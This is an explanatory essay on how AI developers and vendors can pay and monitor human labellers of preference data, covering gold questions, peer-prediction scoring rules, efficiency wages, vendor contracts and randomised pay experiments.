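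A simple version of the trick relies on counting how many labellers have seen each item. Suppose a buyer has 100 gold questions and 100,000 ordinary pairs that each need one label. Fifty labellers each judge 200 items, including 10 gold questions. Together they see each gold question about five times and each ordinary pair at most once, so any item that two of them have seen must be gold.

The buyer can hide the gold pairs by also sending some ordinary pairs to several people, as OpenAI did in its summary project. The extra labels cost money, but the buyer can use them for majority votes.

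The attack did surprisingly little harm when the researchers tested it. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, a longer account of the work, reports that people who used the system spent more time on the questions it flagged but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work went up. People who want to cheat might behave differently from people trying out a researcher's plug-in, especially if they are paid by the task and can save time on the questions the system doesn't flag.

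Gold questions can also help when labellers know which ones they are. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* describes experiments in which people marked objects in images and got feedback on openly identified gold questions. Testing people both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses improved it further. Such feedback can teach people what the buyer wants, but it is less useful for preference labels because labellers may learn to copy the buyer's taste.

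### Easy checks and hard cases

Gold questions with obvious answers measure care only on clear items, and a bonus for answering them correctly gives labellers a reason to guess on the rest. Suppose 70% of the items are clear. A labeller who carefully judges all of those and only 30% of the rest has an average care level of 0.79, but gold questions drawn only from the clear items would put it at 1.

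The safety experiment had this limitation too. Its seven ordinary pairs were also ones where a reward model's confidence in the better answer was at least 90%. The experiment therefore linked passing the gold questions to accuracy on other easy items, and the result may not hold for pairs where the better answer is less clear.

A random sample would include hard items but hardly any rare ones. If one comparison in 500 involves dangerous medical advice, 500 random checks will include about one such case. The buyer can use gold questions to test rare cases as often as it likes.

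A buyer could make a hard question with a certain answer by taking an accurate answer about a drug, changing the dose to a dangerous one, and having a pharmacist confirm the mistake. The flawed history of the word "gaol" in Anthropic's paper would also work. Such questions would cost more than items picked by a reward model, but they would reward labellers for checking facts.

Gold questions on medical topics would test knowledge as well as effort. If people without medical training get these questions right 60% of the time when they try and 50% when they guess, trying raises their pass rate by 10 points, compared with 49 points on an easy gold question. The bonus would therefore have to be about five times as large to make the effort worthwhile. The buyer would do better to screen labellers for medical knowledge and give these items only to those who have it.

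## Can labellers be paid by comparing their answers?

Expert checks and gold questions both cost money, and neither works well on items where careful people disagree. A buyer could instead give the same pair to two labellers and pay them when they agree. This rule, called output agreement, doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

Suppose a careful labeller picks the better answer 80% of the time, and the better answer is on the left half the time. Two careful labellers agree on 68% of pairs, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. Two labellers who always click on the left agree every time, so output agreement, which pays labellers when their answers match, pays them the most for clicking the same side without reading.

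It can also reward lying when everyone else is honest. Suppose 5% of answers are harmful and labellers again judge 80% of them correctly. A labeller who thinks an answer is harmful should expect a second careful labeller to agree only 30% of the time, because most answers that labellers judge harmful are actually harmless. Calling the answer harmless would match the second labeller 70% of the time.

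*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) states that output agreement keeps labellers honest only if they think others most likely reached the same answer. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) gives the example of an online game in which two players score by typing the same label for a picture. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" in case the other player doesn't recognise it.

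### Predicting the other labeller

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. The buyer turns each labeller's answer into a forecast of what another labeller will say, and pays the labeller according to the forecast's accuracy. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that each labeller then does best by answering honestly if the others do too, even if nobody learns the truth.

In the safety example, the buyer turns a label of "harmful" into a forecast that the second labeller has a 30% chance of saying "harmful", and a label of "harmless" into a forecast that the chance is 21%. Someone who thinks the answer is harmful believes the 30% forecast, so they do best by labelling it "harmful", even though the other labeller will probably disagree.

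With only two possible labels, the buyer can get the same effect by paying more for a match on the rarer one. If careful reading costs a labeller 30 cents, the lowest payments that work are about $13.51 for a match on "harmful" and $4.04 for a match on "harmless". A careful labeller then earns an average of $3.41 a label, nearly all of it rent.

To calculate these payments, the buyer must know how common harm is and how accurate the labellers are, and the labellers must believe the same figures. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), which applies peer prediction to language models instead of paid people, calls the need for shared beliefs the biggest barrier to using peer prediction. The paper proves that, even without shared beliefs, honesty stays close to each participant's best choice if the group is large and varied enough.

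Honest labelling is also only one possible equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. If everyone called every answer harmful, each labeller would collect $13.51 every time without reading, and nobody would gain by being the only one to stop.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) spares the buyer from having to know the figures. Labellers give their own answer and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. Answer $k$ then scores

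$$\log \frac{x_k}{y_k}$$

where $x_k$ is the share of labellers who gave that answer and $y_k$ is the average share they predicted (a geometric average). Labellers also earn a separate reward for accurate predictions.

The score is higher for answers that are more common than people expected. Someone who has noticed harm has a reason to think harm is more likely than others realise, so they expect the others to underestimate how many will report it. In the safety example with many labellers, someone who has noticed harm expects 70% of the others to disagree, but still expects to score 0.09 for reporting it and −0.19 for hiding it.

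The labellers still need shared beliefs, and Prelec's original version needs an infinite number of labellers to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016, *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*). Later versions work with small groups, but a developer that normally buys one label per comparison would still have to buy several and ask an extra question each time.

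### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) found a simpler method for labellers who each judge several items. The score is how often two labellers agree on a shared item, minus how often their answers match across different items:

$$P(\text{match on the same item}) - P(\text{match on different items})$$

Two labellers who are each right 80% of the time on evenly split items score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Two who always pick the left-hand answer score 1 − 1 = 0, and two who pick at random score 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

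Labellers report only their own answers. The buyer needs to know only that careful answers to the same item tend to match, not how accurate the labellers are. The items must also be similar enough that labellers can't predict the answer before reading an item.

If a careful reading costs 30 cents and raises a labeller's score by 0.18 points when everyone else is careful, the buyer must pay at least 0.30 / 0.18 = $1.67 a point. If the others are careful on only half their items, reading raises the score by only 0.09 points, and the buyer must pay $3.33 a point. Carelessness can therefore spread, because it lowers what other labellers earn by being careful.

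The rate also depends on how many labels overlap. If only one item in ten goes to a second labeller, the rate rises from $1.67 to $16.67. That is more than the $13.04 bonus needed when an expert checks one label in ten and agrees with careful labellers 73% of the time. But a second labeller costs less than an expert and supplies a label that the buyer can also use in training.

The method is weaker for rare labels. When 5% of answers are harmful, careful labellers still agree on 68% of shared items, but their labels for different items also match 65% of the time. The score falls to 0.03, so the buyer must pay about five times as much per point as for evenly split items.

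A buyer that won't assume careful answers tend to match must give labellers more of the same items. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, prove that no useful score of this kind exists when the number of shared items is fixed at three or fewer. With four or five shared items and two possible answers, exactly one exists, apart from changes of scale. If the number of shared items can vary, a useful score can exist even when the average number is below three.

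*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) points out that results like these usually assume a labeller follows one fixed rule on every item. Real labellers may instead try different rules and see which pay best. The paper proves that, with two possible answers, labellers who learn in certain ways from their past scores end up answering honestly.

### Pairs that share an answer

Comparisons aren't interchangeable, because the results of some help predict the results of others. If most people prefer answer A to B and B to C, they will probably also prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this pattern.

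One labeller compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first labeller prefers A to B, they should expect C to do better against B than against A. So if they pick A, they gain a point if the second labeller picks C and lose a point if the third picks C. If they pick B, they gain a point if the second labeller picks B and lose a point if the third picks A.

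Suppose the Bradley-Terry scores are 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. People then prefer C to B 73% of the time and C to A 27%. Picking A earns 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 points on average, picking B loses 0.46, and guessing at random averages zero. A careful labeller, who picks A 88% of the time, averages 0.35.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% would have earned a positive payment by reporting their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The researchers chose women of similar age and background to limit disagreement, but they report that the rule also held up in more varied groups. Their model addresses whether people answer honestly but leaves out the effort of reading.

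Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, include both, under the same assumptions that developers use to fit reward models. They want a payment rule to meet three conditions: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. The names suggest that the first concerns whether labellers can settle on answering without reading, the second whether honesty is a labeller's best response when others are honest, and the third whether effort is rewarded. They designed their rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, to meet all three, but say only that they "hope to prove" it does.

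### Bonuses with a threshold

Most of these guarantees concern a labeller's average score, but buyers often prefer to pay a bonus to anyone who scores above a threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that a scoring rule that rewards honesty on average can reward lying when pay depends on a threshold.

One example is the peer truth serum, which pays more for a match on a rarer answer. In the safety example, careful labellers call 23% of answers harmful, so a match on "harmful" scores 1/0.23 = 4.35 and a match on "harmless" scores 1/0.77 = 1.30. An honest labeller averages 1.10 and gets the top score on 7% of shared items. A labeller who always says "harmful" averages 1.00 but gets the top score on 23% of them. If the bonus requires a top score, always saying "harmful" more than triples the chance of getting it.

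Zhang, Pennock and colleagues look for scores that give honest labellers at least as good a chance as anyone else of passing any given threshold. A buyer can take any bounded score that is highest on average for honest labellers and use it to set each labeller's chance of winning a fixed prize. But this lottery makes pay depend more on luck. Splitting the items into groups and holding a lottery for each reduces the luck somewhat.

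One proposed method for items with two possible answers is called enforced agreement. The buyer fixes in advance how often each answer should appear, say half left and half right. If a labeller chooses left 70 times out of 100, the buyer switches 20 of those answers, picked at random, to right, then pays for agreement with other labellers. Someone who always chooses left therefore matches others half the time, as a random guesser would. In most of its designers' tests with two possible answers, this score separated effort from luck better than the alternatives that also protect honesty whatever score threshold the buyer sets for payment.

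Enforced agreement doesn't stop labellers from always choosing the longer answer. The longer answer is on the left about half the time, so the buyer switches almost none of their answers.

### Cues that everyone can see

The length rule is an example of Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's main objection to peer prediction. Earlier research had found ways to score answers that paid labellers most when everyone was honest, but the proofs assumed that labellers could learn only what careful reading would tell them about an item. In practice, labellers can also see its length, formatting and spelling at a glance.

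Two labellers who always choose the longer answer agree on every shared item and on half the pairs of different items, so their multi-task score is 0.50. Careful labellers score 0.18. Labellers paid by this score therefore earn nearly three times as much for choosing the longer answer as for reading carefully.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this weakness affects every rule that uses only the labellers' reports and can be applied without knowing how those reports are related. If a cue that takes no effort produces the same pattern of answers as careful reading, labellers who use it earn the same pay for less work. For every such rule, there are therefore situations in which all the labellers would be better off using the cue.

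Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that expert checks work better alone than combined with comparisons between labellers. Suppose careful labellers choose the longer answer 60% of the time. Someone who always chooses the longer answer while the others read carefully then scores 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Reading adds only 0.08 to that score, so the buyer must pay $3.75 a point to cover the 30-cent cost of reading an item. At that rate, each labeller gains about 38 cents an item after the cost of reading if everyone reads, and $1.88 if everyone goes by length.

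The buyer could also pay $10 whenever a checked label matches an expert's. Careful labels match 73% of the time and the length rule matches 60%, so reading adds $1.30 to the expected pay for a checked label. If unchecked labels earn a flat rate, checking just over 23% of labels makes reading worthwhile, whatever other labellers do. If unchecked labels earn the comparison score instead, the buyer has to check 60% before labellers are as well off when they all read as when they all use the length rule.

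Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under natural conditions, no comparison rule they knew of needs fewer checks than a flat rate. They had in mind students grading one another's essays for marks, so they counted the cost of checks but not of pay, while a label buyer has to count both.

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do take pay into account, and set out to "refute, or at least qualify" the conclusion. They rate each method of scoring labellers by comparison according to the share of tasks a buyer would have to check to get equally careful work for the same money. They cite earlier simulations in which comparing answers worked about as well as checking 20% of the tasks, as long as labellers were already fairly careful.

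This reply deals with a different danger. Xu and colleagues assume that labellers honestly report what they learned, and ask whether one person who eases off slightly will lose money, but not whether everyone might move to the length rule together. Paying by comparison could therefore be a cheap way to stop careful labellers from easing off, but useless once the whole team has found a shortcut.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proposes a payment scheme meant to remove the reward for giving a hasty answer that others are likely to give. Its example is the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but experts know it is Maine. An expert paid for agreeing with other labellers would say Florida too. However, experts can usually predict the common mistake, while people who make it can't predict the right answer. The scheme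 therefore lets labellers report both their own judgement and what a less careful person would say, and pays more for information that the hasty answer doesn't contain.

If the buyer can measure the shortcut, it doesn't have to ask. It can limit the comparisons between different items to pairs where the longer answer is on the same side. Labellers who go by length then always agree, on shared and different items alike, so they score zero. Careful labellers score 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16, only slightly less than before. But the buyer has to think of the shortcut first, and one like "sounds more confident" is harder to measure than length.

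### Labellers who ask the same chatbot

Labellers who paste every pair into the same chatbot give answers that agree closely with each other and may also agree with careful people's answers. An ordinary comparison score can therefore rank them above honest labellers.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction as for length. The buyer also has a chatbot label the items, then compares labellers' answers on different items only if the chatbot gave those items the same label. Agreement between labellers counts only to the extent that the chatbot's answers can't explain it.

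The correction would be perfect if the buyer's chatbot accounted for everything the cheats' answers had in common. The researchers tested this with five language models, including GPT-4, and found that it didn't, since even two sets of answers from the same model stayed related after the correction. But people's answers were more closely related to one another than to the chatbot's, provided the buyer used the same model as the cheats.

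That is enough to catch labellers who copy the chatbot on some or all items, but not those who read the answers and then combine their own judgement with the chatbot's. The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, after replacing some of the labellers with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The corrected score ranked an original labeller above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the ordinary multi-task score and 65% for plain agreement.

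The correction also made the method more dependable. In the worst tenth of the simulated mixtures, the ordinary score ranked the original labeller higher at most 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The corresponding figure for the corrected score was 77%. On labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the correction helped by only one or two points, because the ordinary score already worked well.

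The buyer can save money by running its chatbot on only some of the items. Running it on half of them was enough to beat the ordinary score in all but one of the cases tested. A buyer that doesn't know which chatbot cheating labellers use can try several and take each labeller's lowest score.

An 85% success rate is high enough for deciding whose work to review, but too low for deciding whose pay to withhold. If labellers who cheat all use different chatbots, older methods of spotting unusual labellers may work as well. The test also used models that are now old. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that if chatbots become much better judges than people, any agreement left among people after the correction may come from shared mistakes, which the score would then reward.

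### Honest labellers in the minority

A comparison score, like a bonus for matching an expert, gives people with unusual tastes a reason to hide them. Suppose 80% of labellers sincerely prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer concise ones. On pairs with one answer in each style, an honest member of the minority gets a multi-task score of 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, but would score 0.30 by pretending to prefer detail. Subtracting chance agreement (the 0.50) removes the reward for always clicking the same option, but labellers with minority tastes still score higher by conforming.

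Chen and colleagues' rule for comparisons has the same weakness, because it assumes that labellers are alike before they see the answers. Chen and colleagues expect this assumption to be reasonable for judging the quality of chatbot answers, but not for politics. Prelec's truth serum should do better in theory, since a minority answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. But this depends on labellers sharing beliefs, and people who disagree about politics may also disagree about how many others think as they do.

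Paying for agreement can also sway labellers with weak opinions. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) considers labellers whose views vary in strength but who must answer yes or no. A labeller who finds an answer only just harmful may expect most others to call it harmless, and so call it harmless too. If labellers near the threshold for calling an answer harmful switch, the threshold moves, and those now closest to it have a reason to switch as well. A team paid for agreement could gradually loosen its standard of harm without anyone deciding to.

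A buyer could protect labellers with minority tastes by comparing them only with others who seem to share those tastes. But labellers who sincerely like long answers can produce exactly the same labels as labellers who pick long answers to avoid reading. The buyer can't distinguish the two groups with a score based only on those labels, and needs outside evidence, such as gold questions on which the shorter answer is clearly right.

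## Can the prospect of future work secure quality?

Higher base pay can make labellers careful if bad work may lose them the next batch, but not if they do only one batch. A buyer can stop offering someone work without proof that would satisfy a court, so the threat of removal can protect quality that no contract could define. OpenAI used this threat on its summary project, where it fired the worst of its hourly-paid labellers.

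### What the job must be worth

The threat of removal deters poor work only if the labeller would rather keep the job. If a fired worker could immediately get an equally good job, firing would be no punishment and everyone would shirk. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, use this to explain why employers might pay more than they need to attract workers, which economists call paying an efficiency wage.

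Suppose careless work saves a labeller $200 worth of effort a week. The vendor catches it 20% of the time and removes the labeller. The project also has a chance $b$ of ending each week, however good the work is. Let $s$ be the weekly amount by which the job beats the labeller's best alternative, after subtracting the effort of working carefully. If a dollar later is worth as much as a dollar now, the labeller does best to be careful when

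$$200 \le 0.2 \times (1-b) \times \frac{s}{b}$$

The left-hand side is what a labeller saves by being careless for one week. On the right, 0.2 is the chance that the vendor notices, and $1-b$ is the chance that there would have been work the next week. The last term is what the job would be worth if work continued, given that it lasts $1/b$ weeks on average.

If the project has a 10% chance of ending each week, the job must pay about $111 a week above the labeller's alternative. If the chance is 50%, it must pay $1,000. Catching carelessness twice as often halves the premium:

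| Chance that the project ends each week | Premium if the vendor catches 20% | Premium if the vendor catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $53 | $26 |
| 10% | $111 | $56 |
| 25% | $333 | $167 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $500 |

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, employers can catch workers at any moment, not just at the end of a week. Their formula would change the $111 figure to $100 and the $1,000 figure to $500. Under either assumption, employers have to pay more for good behaviour when projects are short.

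A vendor can't control when a client ends a project, but it can move careful labellers to another one. If it does so 80% of the time, a careful labeller on a project with a 50% chance of ending has only a 10% chance of losing their job, and the premium falls from $1,000 back to $111. Without such a promise, a labeller who knows that this is the last week has no future work to lose by being careless, so no premium will secure quality.

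The premium also depends on how easily labellers can find work elsewhere. If someone removed from the 10% project has a 25% chance each week of finding an equally good one, the premium rises to about $389. Shapiro and Stiglitz apply this to a whole labour market. When every employer pays extra, the threat of firing works only because fired workers have to wait for another job.

Their model also predicts that firms will pay identical workers different wages if shirking costs some firms more or is harder for them to detect. This might explain part of the gap between vendors that pay $50 an hour for safety work and those that pay $150.

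### Why the buyer's promise must be believable

Instead of paying more every week, the vendor could promise a bonus for each week in which it finds no carelessness. A careless labeller would lose the bonus 20% of the time, so it must be at least $1,000 to outweigh the $200 saved by being careless. The vendor could take that bonus out of the ordinary pay of a lawyer who earns several thousand dollars a week, but not out of the $435 a week that the median worker in the union's survey reported, because base pay can't be negative.

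At the end of the week, however, the vendor already has the labels and can save $1,000 by claiming they were poor. If labellers respond by never trusting it again, the vendor will keep its promise only when it would otherwise lose at least $1,000 in future profit. With a 10% chance of the project ending each week, a careful labeller must therefore bring the vendor at least $111 a week more than it could earn without that person's care. With a 50% chance, the minimum rises to $1,000 a week.

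These amounts are the same as before because efficiency wages and bonuses both depend on the total gain from staying together. MacLeod (1999), in *A Note on the Optimality of Bonus Pay*, recalls his earlier result with James Malcomson that they are "two sides of the same coin". In the example, the labeller's and vendor's gains must add up to $111 a week. The threat of removal keeps the labeller careful if most of that gain goes to the labeller, while a vendor that gets most of it can credibly promise a large bonus.

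A relational contract is an informal agreement that both sides keep for the sake of future dealings. Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2025), in *To discriminate or not to discriminate*, credit a 2003 paper by Levin with first working out the best such agreement when the buyer sees neither effort nor costs. Halac (2012) explains that the value of the relationship limits what each side can credibly promise, and then examines what happens when the two sides don't fully know that value. Most labellers are in this position because they don't know who the client is or whether it will renew the project.

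### When the two sides disagree about the work

A vendor and a labeller may also honestly disagree about whether the work was good. Lang (2023) points out that pay based on a buyer's private judgement has to motivate the worker without giving the buyer a reason to lie. Lang cites MacLeod's 2003 result that this is impossible if all the money stays between the two. A vendor that saves money by giving a bad review will always give one, so the vendor's total payment must be the same whatever the review. The labeller's pay can then depend on the review only if somebody else receives the difference.

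In a 1999 note, MacLeod works out a contract that avoids this problem. The labeller receives a bonus whenever the buyer calls the work acceptable. If the buyer calls it unacceptable and the labeller disagrees, the buyer pays a penalty to a third party. The labeller's own pay doesn't depend on whether they dispute the review, so they have no reason to lie either.

Suppose the bonus is $100 and, when the buyer thinks a batch is good, the labeller agrees 80% of the time. A buyer who falsely calls the batch bad saves $100 but has an 80% chance of paying the penalty, so the penalty must be at least $125. With 60% agreement, it would have to be about $167. An honest buyer must also pay it after disliking work that the labeller thought was good. Incentives therefore cost more when people judge the same work differently, and the buyer settles for less effort. MacLeod treats the degree of agreement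 as a measure of trust.

Companies don't normally pay fines to third parties over staff reviews, but MacLeod suggests that other losses can also deter unfair reviews. A firm loses what it spent training a worker if an unfair review makes the worker quit. It may also lose its reputation as a fair employer. Both losses are small for a vendor that trains people briefly and has a queue of applicants.

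MacLeod concludes that an efficiency wage is never the best contract in this setting. *A Foundation for Efficiency Wage Contracts* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion for a continuing job in which only the employer sees how good the work is. Under its assumptions, the best contract combines pay above the worker's alternative, pass-or-fail reviews and the threat of dismissal. Each review depends only on the work since the last one.

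Dismissal is the more practical option for a labelling vendor because it needs no third party. MacLeod also explains why workers might trust an employer to use it fairly. An employer that must pay a replacement the same high wage saves nothing by firing someone unfairly. Workers lose this reassurance if the vendor can hire the next labeller for less.

### Developers, vendors and hidden faults

A developer can use future work to discipline a vendor too. Albano, Cesi and Iozzi study a buyer that repeatedly auctions a project to two firms. The buyer sees the quality of each delivery but can't prove it in court.

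Suppose two vendors compete for each batch of labels, and each vendor's basic cost is equally likely to be $100,000 or $120,000. Careful checking costs another $20,000 and is worth $40,000 to the developer. A vendor profits only when its own cost is low and its rival's is high. This happens one time in four and earns the vendor $20,000, an average of $5,000 per batch. Skipping the checks saves $20,000 once, so a vendor must expect at least four more auctions for checking to be worthwhile. That requires at least an 80% chance, after each batch, that there will be another.

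The developer can punish a careless vendor with a past-performance score that adds $40,000 to its later bids when the developer compares them. It can instead lower the reserve price, the most it will pay any vendor, to $100,000. In this example, either punishment eliminates the offender's future profit, so both deter carelessness equally well. But the lower reserve price also applies to the innocent vendor, and neither vendor can then afford careful checks. With the score, the innocent vendor keeps supplying good labels, although it can charge more because it faces less competition.

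The developer could also set a low reserve price from the start, so that only a vendor with low costs can bid. This saves money but leaves the developer without labels whenever both vendors' costs are high. The vendors also have less profit to lose, so the developer has to accept lower quality. Albano, Cesi and Iozzi find that this is the better choice only when the project itself isn't worth much to the buyer.

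More competition can weaken a vendor's incentive to be honest. With four vendors instead of two, each would make a profit on only one batch in sixteen, or $1,250 a batch on average. A vendor would then stay honest only if the chance of another auction were at least 94% each time. *Reputational Commitments and Collusion in Procurement* (Calzolari and Spagnolo, 2006) finds that a buyer may want to invite fewer suppliers and hold auctions more often. Under a long contract, a supplier that cuts corners can keep doing so until the contract ends.

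Shorter contracts help only if good suppliers can expect to win more of them, which they can't when a project simply stops. Shorter contracts also make it easier for a small group of suppliers to agree on high prices. Calzolari and Spagnolo add that such collusion can raise quality, because colluding suppliers have more profit to lose.

This assumes that the developer can recognise bad work. A vendor usually knows more about its labels than the developer, and it may gain by hiding faults. Suppose it finds, just before delivery, that one team clicked at random. Replacing the team's labels would cost $20,000, and the developer has a 20% chance of noticing the fault and dropping the vendor. The vendor gains by delivering the bad labels unless its future business with the developer is worth more than $100,000. If the vendor has no time to replace the labels, it will report the fault only if the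 developer treats vendors that admit faults better than vendors it catches.

The developer could ask the vendor to rate individual labellers. *Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations* (2023) considers a similar arrangement, in which an employer pays according to a team's output and a manager's rating of a worker. The employer can achieve no more with a detailed scale than with two grades. A developer that wants to motivate labellers would therefore gain nothing by asking the vendor for marks out of ten instead of two grades, although they might help it assign labellers to suitable tasks.

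The vendor's promises to labellers also depend on the developer continuing the project. If the developer has a 10% chance of ending the project each week and the vendor has a separate 10% chance of letting a careful labeller go for its own reasons, the weekly premium rises from $111 to about $235.

### Do ratings and removals improve labels?

Removing careless labellers can improve a team even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose half the team is careless, and each week the vendor removes 20% of the remaining careless labellers and, by mistake, 5% of the remaining careful ones. After ten weeks, 85% of the remaining labellers are careful, but the vendor has also lost 40% of the careful labellers it started with.

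Wrongly removing careful labellers also weakens the incentive, because being careful no longer guarantees that a labeller keeps the job. In the $111 example, wrongly removing 5% of careful labellers a week raises the premium to about $215, and removing 10% raises it to about $422.

Amazon Mechanical Turk gives each worker an approval rate, the share of their tasks that buyers accepted, and many buyers admit only workers above some threshold. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reviews research on where to set this threshold. A 2014 study recommended requiring at least 500 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate. A 2021 study found that quality dropped significantly below about 2,500 tasks and a 99% approval rate.

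These measurements suggest that ratings help buyers find good workers, but they don't show that the fear of a lower rating makes workers more careful, since careful workers would have higher ratings anyway. Ratings also fail to screen out a lot of bad work. Huang and colleagues admitted only workers with a 97% approval rate and at least 100 completed tasks to their survey, and still had to discard 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete.

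A strict threshold is harder on honest newcomers than on experienced workers. If buyers wrongly reject one task in 200, about 9% of careful workers who have done 100 tasks will fall below a 99% approval rate, but almost none of those who have done 2,500 will. Tiers can also exclude people. Mechanical Turk's "Masters" status gives access to some tasks, but workers say that Amazon stopped awarding it in 2019. In the survey, 56% called Masters status an unreasonable requirement.

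The rest of the survey's evidence is self-reported. Of the workers, 73% said that bonuses increase their effort, and 49% said that higher pay does. But some doubted that buyers would pay the bonuses, and one pointed out that buyers can take as long as they like. Some 40% said that a buyer's record of approving other workers' work affects how hard they try. These answers fit the theory that incentives depend on trust, though people's accounts of their own effort may not match what they do.

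One worker said that extremely high pay makes people rush, because other workers will soon finish the batch. An efficiency wage should have the opposite effect, but only if workers have future work to lose. Minimum task times can also fail, and 41.5% of workers said they fill the required time by doing other things. Another problem is that 22% said a buyer had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast, though the survey couldn't check these claims.

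Buyers might try to strengthen the threat of removal by sharing blacklists. *Should I share or should I not?* (Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues, 2025) shows how sharing can instead weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose one vendor wrongly bans 1% of careful labellers a month and another wrongly bans 10%. A careful labeller who works for both would last 100 months on average with the first vendor if each kept its own list, but about nine months if they shared one. The first vendor's labellers then have less reason to be careful, because the second vendor's mistakes can also get them banned from the first.

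Sharing also increases the temptation to cheat, because a supplier who expects to be banned everywhere has little to lose by being careless with every buyer first. A careful supplier may avoid the buyer that makes more mistakes, to protect its work with the other. The model assumes that bans are permanent and that buyers always catch real cheats. Making bans temporary or allowing appeals would reduce the damage, especially for preference labels, where a reviewer can easily mistake an unusual opinion for a careless one.

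## What did experiments that varied pay find?

Experiments that assign pay at random can test whether workers try harder for more money. Random assignment also separates people working harder from harder-working people choosing the job, two effects that were mixed together under the auto glass company's piece rates. Most of the experiments on online work used Amazon Mechanical Turk and tasks with right answers, such as finding typos.

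### Higher pay with no conditions

In the theory of hidden effort, guaranteed pay affects who takes a job but not how carefully they work. Mason and Watts (2009) tested this in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*. They paid people a fixed amount for each set of traffic-camera images they put in order, as The Penn Gazette describes. People could do as many sets as they liked. When the pay was higher, they did more sets but were no more accurate. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find this unsurprising, because someone paid a fixed rate per task earns more by doing each one just well enough and moving on.

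Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, a study of 359 workers in the United States. The job was a half-hour questionnaire, followed by a second several weeks later. The first paid $0.50, $1 or $2, and the second paid the same, twice as much or four times as much.

The researchers measured carelessness in several ways, including five questions that told people which answer to select. Workers passed an average of 4.5 of these in the first questionnaire, and the pay groups did not differ significantly. Among workers who came back, those with higher initial pay gave more consistent answers about their personality, but the other measures showed no clear pattern.

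Pay had a much larger effect on who came back:

| First payment | Returned for the same pay | Returned for twice the pay | Returned for four times the pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| $1 | 35% | 38% | 55% |
| $2 | 45% | 43% | 70% |

Each group had about 40 people, so chance alone would typically move any of these figures by seven or eight points. The overall pattern is still clear, and it fits the prediction that price determines who supplies labels. However, the researchers posted the nine versions one after another between January and May, with the pay advertised, so different people may have signed up for each.

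*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reported a different result. The researchers asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents. Some workers, chosen at random, were then told they would get another dollar however many typos they found. They found 1.3 more typos on average than those who got only the 50 cents (p = 0.036; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 4% of the time).

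This may be because workers didn't think of the pay as guaranteed. Buyers on Mechanical Turk can reject work, which denies the worker payment and lowers their approval rating, and buyers rarely say what they will accept. To test this, the researchers promised half the workers that they would be paid if they found even one typo. Workers given this promise found fewer typos than the others, by 1.5 among those without the extra dollar and 1.3 among those with it.

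Ho and colleagues therefore add workers' beliefs to the usual model of hidden effort. A worker chooses the quality $q$ that maximises

$$p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

where $p$ is the base pay, $b$ is the bonus and $c(q)$ is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose careful work costs a labeller 30 cents, and the labeller thinks that guessing would raise the chance of rejection by 20 percentage points. Care is then worthwhile once the base pay reaches $1.50, even without a bonus. If the labeller thinks the buyer accepts everything, no base pay is high enough.

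A higher rate should raise effort only when people are unsure whether their work will pass, which could explain why the studies' results differ. Ho and colleagues point out that earlier experiments often used easy tasks, which people did well even for low pay, or gave instructions that may have told workers what to expect.

### Bonuses for accurate work

In the same proofreading experiment, another group could earn the extra dollar only by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. They too found 1.3 more typos than workers with no bonus (p = 0.042). Since just under half of them earned the bonus, the average cost was 97 cents a worker, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the dollar.

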